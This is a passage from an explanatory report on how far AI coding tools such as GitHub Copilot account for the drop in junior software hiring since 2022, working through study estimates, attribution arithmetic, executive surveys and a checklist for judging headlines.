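| Bonin and colleagues | First using AI in 2023, according to a survey | Each firm's earlier path, then non-adopters | Employment down 11%, only in small firms |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Spending $100 a month for three months | Firms that start later | Entry-level headcount up 12% at heavy spenders |

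These definitions of adoption identify very different groups of firms. Only 3.7% of firms had advertised for an integrator, while 62% of GitHub's large customers had bought Copilot. Survey estimates of AI use also vary widely. The US Census Bureau estimated that 17 to 20% of businesses used AI in the first half of 2026, while a survey of executives found that 78% of US firms were using it in late 2025.

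Even with a perfect measure of adoption, two studies could find opposite effects because AI does two things at once. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, separate them. One is a productivity effect on the whole firm, which may grow and need more people of every kind. The other is a change in the tasks left for each type of worker. Raymond and Dillon use a similar breakdown, which in words is:

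juniors needed = total software work × share of it given to juniors / work each junior gets through

Suppose AI makes everyone 15% more productive, and juniors' share of the work drops from 40% to 36% because seniors now do some of it with AI. What happens to jobs depends on how much more software the firm decides to build:

| | Software work grows 10% | Software work grows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs | −14% | +2% |
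| Senior jobs | +2% | +21% |
| Juniors relative to seniors | −16% | −16% |

A study of slow-growing firms would report that AI destroys junior jobs, while a study of fast-growing firms would report that it creates them. A study comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm would find the same 16% relative loss in both groups of firms, but wouldn't show whether the number of junior jobs had risen or fallen. Large, old GitHub customers probably resemble the firms in the left-hand column, and heavy AI spenders on Ramp probably resemble those in the right-hand column.

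Chandar and Klein Teeselink's own figures fall in between. At companies that adopted AI, senior employment rose by 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell by 3%, according to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026). Junior employment therefore fell by about 9% relative to senior employment. But the five years go back to the hiring boom, so AI may not have caused all of that decline. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, whose data mostly predate ChatGPT, also found that firms needed fewer people in jobs exposed to AI but grew enough elsewhere to keep total employment about level.

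Selection adds another bias, which makes AI look better for headcount and worse for hires. Only the contract reviews in the Copilot study led firms to adopt at different times for reasons that had little to do with their growth. For junior software jobs, that study is therefore more informative than the other three combined, despite its wide margin of error.

### What employers say about AI and jobs

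Some employers say AI is the reason for job cuts. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, used it to justify laying off 40% of the staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Snap and Cisco have also cited AI, according to *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* in HRD, a personnel trade publication.

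Critics call some of these statements "AI washing", meaning that a company cites AI to cover other reasons. Saying that AI lets a company do more with fewer people sounds like good management and may please investors, while saying that it hired too many people admits a mistake. When Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet made their big cuts in the winter of 2022 to 2023, their executives blamed the pandemic and the economy. Executives can now cite AI, whether or not the underlying reasons have changed.

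The size of a job cut can suggest whether AI explains it. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raises labour productivity at European firms by 4%. At that rate, a company could do the same work with about 4% fewer people, far short of the 40% that Block cut. Block could be far better at using AI than the average European firm, but that would need evidence, such as whether it was using the tools before the cut, whether the people it let go did work the tools can do, and whether similar companies that used little AI cut as deeply.

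The charge is hard to prove in any single case, because a company can have both motives. A company that over-hired in 2021 may not feel able to lay people off until its remaining engineers have coding assistants. Companies may also play down AI's role, because staff and the public dislike hearing that software has replaced people.

Executives have less incentive to impress investors when they answer anonymous surveys, and there they report much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. The American executives expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% over the next three years, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026). In a separate survey, American finance chiefs expected a fall of less than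 0.4% in 2026, with large firms planning cuts and small ones planning modest growth.

These answers are weak evidence about junior engineers. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the average firm, which had more than 8,000 employees, hired 16 fewer technical staff in the year after its review. An executive there could truthfully answer that AI had made no difference to employment. Chief executives and finance directors may not even know about the effect if it comes from team leaders not asking for another junior.

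Hiring managers' forecasts have been no more reliable. In an April 2024 survey cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But the rate at which juniors left AI-adopting firms fell relative to other firms, and the Copilot study found no measurable rise in separations.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, warn against treating executives' public statements about AI and jobs as systematic evidence, which seems right. The statements show that managers think about AI when they set budgets, which makes it more plausible that some have held back vacancies. They don't show how many jobs AI has eliminated. Adding up the layoffs that companies attribute to AI wouldn't show this either, because the total would include false attributions and leave out every vacancy that a firm quietly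 dropped.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a US Senate bill from Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, would require major companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026). Companies would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI.

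## Working out AI's share of the decline

Raymond and Dillon calculate that GitHub Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring at large firms from 2022 to 2024. The range is wide because nobody has measured how Copilot changed hiring at firms that would have bought it without a contract review prompting them. The estimate covers technical staff at every level, and the published figures can't be used to repeat the calculation for juniors alone.

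### The calculation

To work out AI's share, researchers choose one outcome and one period, such as quarterly technical hires in 2022 and in 2024. They estimate later hiring without AI, subtract the actual hires and divide the result by the total fall:

AI's share = (later hiring without AI − actual later hiring) / (earlier hiring − actual later hiring)

Most studies express AI's effect as a percentage, so the number of hires a firm would have made without AI has to be calculated from the number it did make. If AI cut a firm's hiring by 20% and the firm made 40 hires, those 40 are 80% of the total without AI, so that total is 50. Adding 20% to 40 gives only 48, which understates the loss.

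In Raymond and Dillon's sample, the average firm made 55.3 technical hires a quarter in 2022 and 39.2 in 2024, a fall of 29%. They estimate that Copilot also reduced hiring by 29% at the firms that bought it because of a review. By that estimate, an adopter that made 39 hires a quarter in 2024 would have made about 55 without Copilot, the same as the average firm in 2022. About half the firms had Copilot by 2024, so on this rough calculation Copilot explains about half of the fall.

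### Which firms did Copilot affect?

That shortcut treats every buyer alike. Raymond and Dillon did the full calculation under three different assumptions about which firms the effect reaches:

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the 16.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm lost hires at the average rate for firms that reached a review, whether or not they bought Copilot | 1.7 | 10% |
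| Only compliers, which bought Copilot because of the review, lost hires | 3 | 19% |
| Every adopter lost hires at the same rate as compliers | 8.1 | 51% |

Raymond and Dillon's quarterly estimates can be used to roughly reproduce the 10% figure. They set the effect to zero in the quarter of the review. In the next four quarters, firms lost 2.1, 5.1, 6.5 and 7.6 hires for every 100 they made. The average over the five quarters is 4.3, and 4.3% of 39.2 hires is 1.7. This figure is low partly because many firms still waiting for a review also bought Copilot, so comparing them with reviewed firms picks up only the extra purchases that the reviews caused.

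The 19% figure is higher mainly because adopters are bigger than other firms and hire more people, so the same percentage cut removes more hires. But it still leaves out most adopters, because the calculation assumes Copilot had no effect at firms that would have bought it anyway. A year after the reviews, compliers made up only about a fifth of all firms.

The 51% figure assumes that Copilot cut hiring as much at those other adopters as at compliers. If it cut their hiring by half as much, the total would be about 5.6 lost hires per firm and Copilot's share about 35%.

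The 51% estimate may be too high, because it implies that adopters would have cut their hiring very little between 2022 and 2024 if they had not bought Copilot. At firms that never bought it, the monthly hiring rate fell by a third, from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Adopters had a bigger boom in 2021 and a steeper fall in 2022, so they would probably not have avoided most of the slump without Copilot. Some of the fall at non-adopters could also be due to AI if, for example, managers held back vacancies because of what they expected the tools to do. That would raise AI's total share without raising Copilot's.

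The range from 10% to 51% reflects only the choice of assumption, and the statistical uncertainty is larger. The 95% interval for the 29% effect runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. In the rough calculation, those endpoints give shares of about 190% and −10%. A share above 100% means that hiring would have grown between 2022 and 2024 without Copilot.

### The four caveats

Raymond and Dillon call these figures illustrative and give four reasons.

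The 10% figure may be too low. It uses Copilot's average effect over the year after each firm's review, a year that began in early 2023 for some firms, to explain a fall between the calendar years 2022 and 2024. If the effect was still growing at the end of that first year, the average understates the effect in 2024. Using only the estimate for the fourth quarter after the review would raise the figure to about 18%.

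The estimates also give every firm equal weight and leave out quarters in which a firm hired nobody. Using them to calculate the number of lost hires assumes that Copilot cut hiring by the same percentage at a firm that hires 500 people a quarter as at one that hires five. The biggest recruiters account for most hires, so AI's share of the decline could be quite different if Copilot affected their hiring more or less than other firms'.

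AI's share could be higher than 51%, because firms that bought Copilot early may have lost more hires than compliers did. They could equally have lost fewer, because they may have started with a weaker version or used it to take on more projects.

Finally, the calculation assumes that Copilot had no effect on firms without it. If adopters turn away ten engineers and other firms in the sample hire four of them, the sample as a whole has lost six hires, not ten. The calculation can also understate the loss, because an adopter that takes customers from a rival may cause the rival to hire less.

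### Why there is no figure for juniors

The effect on junior software engineers was larger than on technical staff in general. Hiring of junior engineers fell by about 40% among compliers, although the interval runs from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. This seems to imply that AI's share of the junior decline is larger too.

It may be, but the share also depends on how far junior hiring fell in total, and Raymond and Dillon don't report that. They estimate that a complying firm hired about seven fewer juniors a quarter in coding-heavy roles, which gives the top half of the fraction without the bottom half. Suppose that half of all firms had Copilot, that every one of them cut junior software hiring by 40%, and that adopters and other firms were the same size. The share then depends entirely on the missing number:

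| If junior software hiring fell by | Copilot's share would be |
|---|---|
| 29% | 82% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |

These figures are not estimates, and they rest on the generous assumption behind the 51%. AI could affect juniors more than experienced engineers without accounting for a larger share of the decline in junior hiring. Forsythe found that hiring of young workers falls faster than hiring of experienced ones in ordinary downturns, so higher interest rates and over-hiring probably cut junior hiring by more than 29%.

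Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, offer some evidence that AI's share of the decline is larger for juniors. In Lightcast's job adverts, junior software developer vacancies fell 14 to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. This relative fall was larger than in related technical occupations, so a general drop in hiring of beginners is a less likely explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet also used Lightcast data and found that junior and senior adverts fell in parallel, but they looked at all occupations highly exposed to AI together, and software may differ from the rest.

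The 14 to 15% is the fall in junior adverts relative to senior ones. If senior adverts fell by 40%, for example, junior adverts would have fallen by about 49%, and the comparison would account for only nine of those 49 points. It can't show how many of the other 40 were due to AI, because it leaves out anything that cut junior and senior adverts by the same percentage.

### From a share of hiring to a share of joblessness

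The fall in hiring is only one reason graduates struggle to find work. More people are also competing for the openings that remain, and AI can explain only part of the fall in openings.

Suppose that 100 people were looking for junior software jobs in 2022 and there were 100 openings. Two years later there are 120 people and 75 openings, so 45 people miss out. With 100 openings, 20 would still have missed out, so 20 of the 45 are due to the larger number of seekers. The other 25 are due to the fall in openings. If AI's share of that fall is the same as Copilot's share of the fall in technical hiring, the results are:

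| AI's share of the fall in openings | Openings lost to AI, out of 25 | AI's share of the 45 without a job |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 6% |
| 19% | 4.75 | 11% |
| 51% | 12.75 | 28% |

AI could therefore have caused half of the hiring slump but little more than a quarter of the joblessness in the same market. The numbers of job seekers and openings are invented, and the example assumes that nobody who fails to get a junior software job finds another kind of work. A real calculation would need the number of people looking for junior software jobs, which no official statistic counts.

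### Why shares from different studies don't add up

Raymond and Dillon's estimate that Copilot accounts for 51% can't be added to Tucker's estimate that monetary policy shocks account for at most a quarter, leaving 24% for over-hiring and tax, because the two estimates are shares of different declines. Raymond and Dillon study a fall in the number of technical hires at large multinationals, while Tucker studies a fall in employment among 22 to 24-year-olds in exposed industries, measured relative to less exposed ones.

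Interest rates can account for a small share of the relative decline in hiring but a large share of the total decline. Suppose higher rates cut hiring from 100 to 80 in every industry. In industries exposed to AI, rates remove another 2 hires and AI removes 8, leaving 70. The relative decline is the gap of 10 between exposed and other industries, and rates account for 2 of that, or a fifth. But hiring in the exposed industries fell by 30 in total, and rates account for 22 of that, or nearly three quarters.

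A relative decline is also easy to misread as a loss of jobs. The headline figure in the November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues was a 16% relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations. That could mean that 16% of their jobs disappeared, or that their employment stayed level while the comparison group's grew by 19%. The starting date matters too, because 13 points of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 only reversed an earlier rise.

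Causes also interact, for instance when tight budgets lead firms to buy coding tools sooner. In this invented case, the overlap is large:

| Junior hires per year | Low interest rates | High interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 100 | 80 |
| AI tools on sale | 95 | 60 |

Hiring fell from 100 to 60. Without AI it would have been 80, so AI accounts for 20 of the 40 lost hires, or half. Without the rate rises it would have been 95, so the rate rises account for 35, or 88%. The shares add up to 138% because some hires disappear only when both causes are present, and both shares count them. An economist who wants the shares to add up to 100% has to choose a rule for dividing those hires, and the data can't determine which rule is right.

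Adding up the effects at individual firms has a similar problem, since people turned away by one employer can find work at another. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* says the 500,000 coding jobs in Crane and Soto's gap would probably have existed without large language models. But many of the people affected probably found other work, and Crane and Soto's method can't separate the effect of AI from that of offshoring.

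### Coding agents are newer than the estimates

Raymond and Dillon's employment data end in June 2025, so their estimates of AI's share all reflect tools that mostly completed code and answered questions. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, as the company rolled out Claude Code and GitHub's own agent. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, than they would have otherwise. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study.

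If merged pull requests measured work fairly and a firm wanted no more software than before, a 24% gain would let it manage with about 19% fewer engineers. But Savelieva notes that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers, and firms often want more software when it becomes cheaper to write.

Firms may also be unable to use all the extra code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which engineers check each other's changes before merging them. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

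If senior engineers do most of that reviewing, agents could make them scarcer without creating work for juniors. Agents could also do more of the small, well-defined tasks that firms used to give to beginners. Either would raise AI's share of the junior slump above what the Copilot data show. But a firm that can't release the extra code has less reason to cut staff. AI's share in late 2026 could be higher or lower than in 2024, and applying the 2024 figures to today's market assumes it hasn't changed.

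### A checklist for published claims

Asking five questions catches most of the errors in claims about AI and junior jobs. The table applies them to two headlines. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, September 2026) reported figures on New York City from the Center for an Urban Future, a non-profit. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (January 2026) takes the other side.

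| Question | "AI really is eviscerating entry-level jobs" | "The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI" |
|---|---|---|
| What fell, and for whom? | Adverts for entry-level computer and mathematical jobs in one city | Job prospects of young adults in general, with rising unemployment as the evidence |
| Since when? | 2022, the year software adverts peaked | 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available |
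| What stands in for hiring without the supposed cause? | Nothing | The order of events |
| What else happened at the same time? | Rate rises and the end of over-hiring | The end of over-hiring and the tax change |
| How large is the supposed cause's share? | Adverts fell 49%, but AI has no share of that | "More than" AI's, which dates can't establish |

The 49% fall is real and steep, but it isn't clearly specific to junior jobs, let alone due to AI. Indeed's national index of software adverts at all levels fell by more than 60% from its 2022 peak to mid-2026. To blame AI, Wilkins would at least need to show that senior adverts in New York fell less, and that the difference was larger than in an ordinary downturn. The article is more careful than its headline. It mentions over-hiring, and Wilkins thinks entry-level jobs would be highly unlikely to recover if every chatbot shut down tomorrow.

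Axios has better evidence for its claim, because the slump began before ChatGPT, when interest rates were rising fastest. That supports rates as a starting cause. It doesn't show that they did more damage than AI over the whole period, because a later cause can still have a large effect. Unemployment among young adults is also weak evidence about software, since most of them work in other fields.

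Some writers go further and rule AI out. The Stanford Review's *The Class of 2026 Is Struggling to Find Jobs* denies in the rest of its headline that AI is the reason, and blames low interest rates, the rapid rises that followed and the tax change. In effect, this puts AI's share at about zero. The Copilot study's error margins include zero, but its central estimates are all higher, and it is hard to explain by budgets alone why the losses are concentrated among junior coders.

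The headline of Rogelberg's Fortune article suggested that something other than AI was causing graduates' troubles. Torsten Slok, the economist the article relied on, was more cautious. He had written that the slowdown in exposed sectors probably came from a combination of factors "rather than only AI", which implies that AI played some part. Slok counted warehousing and transport support among the highly exposed sectors, so his analysis provides little evidence for or against an effect of AI on software engineers.
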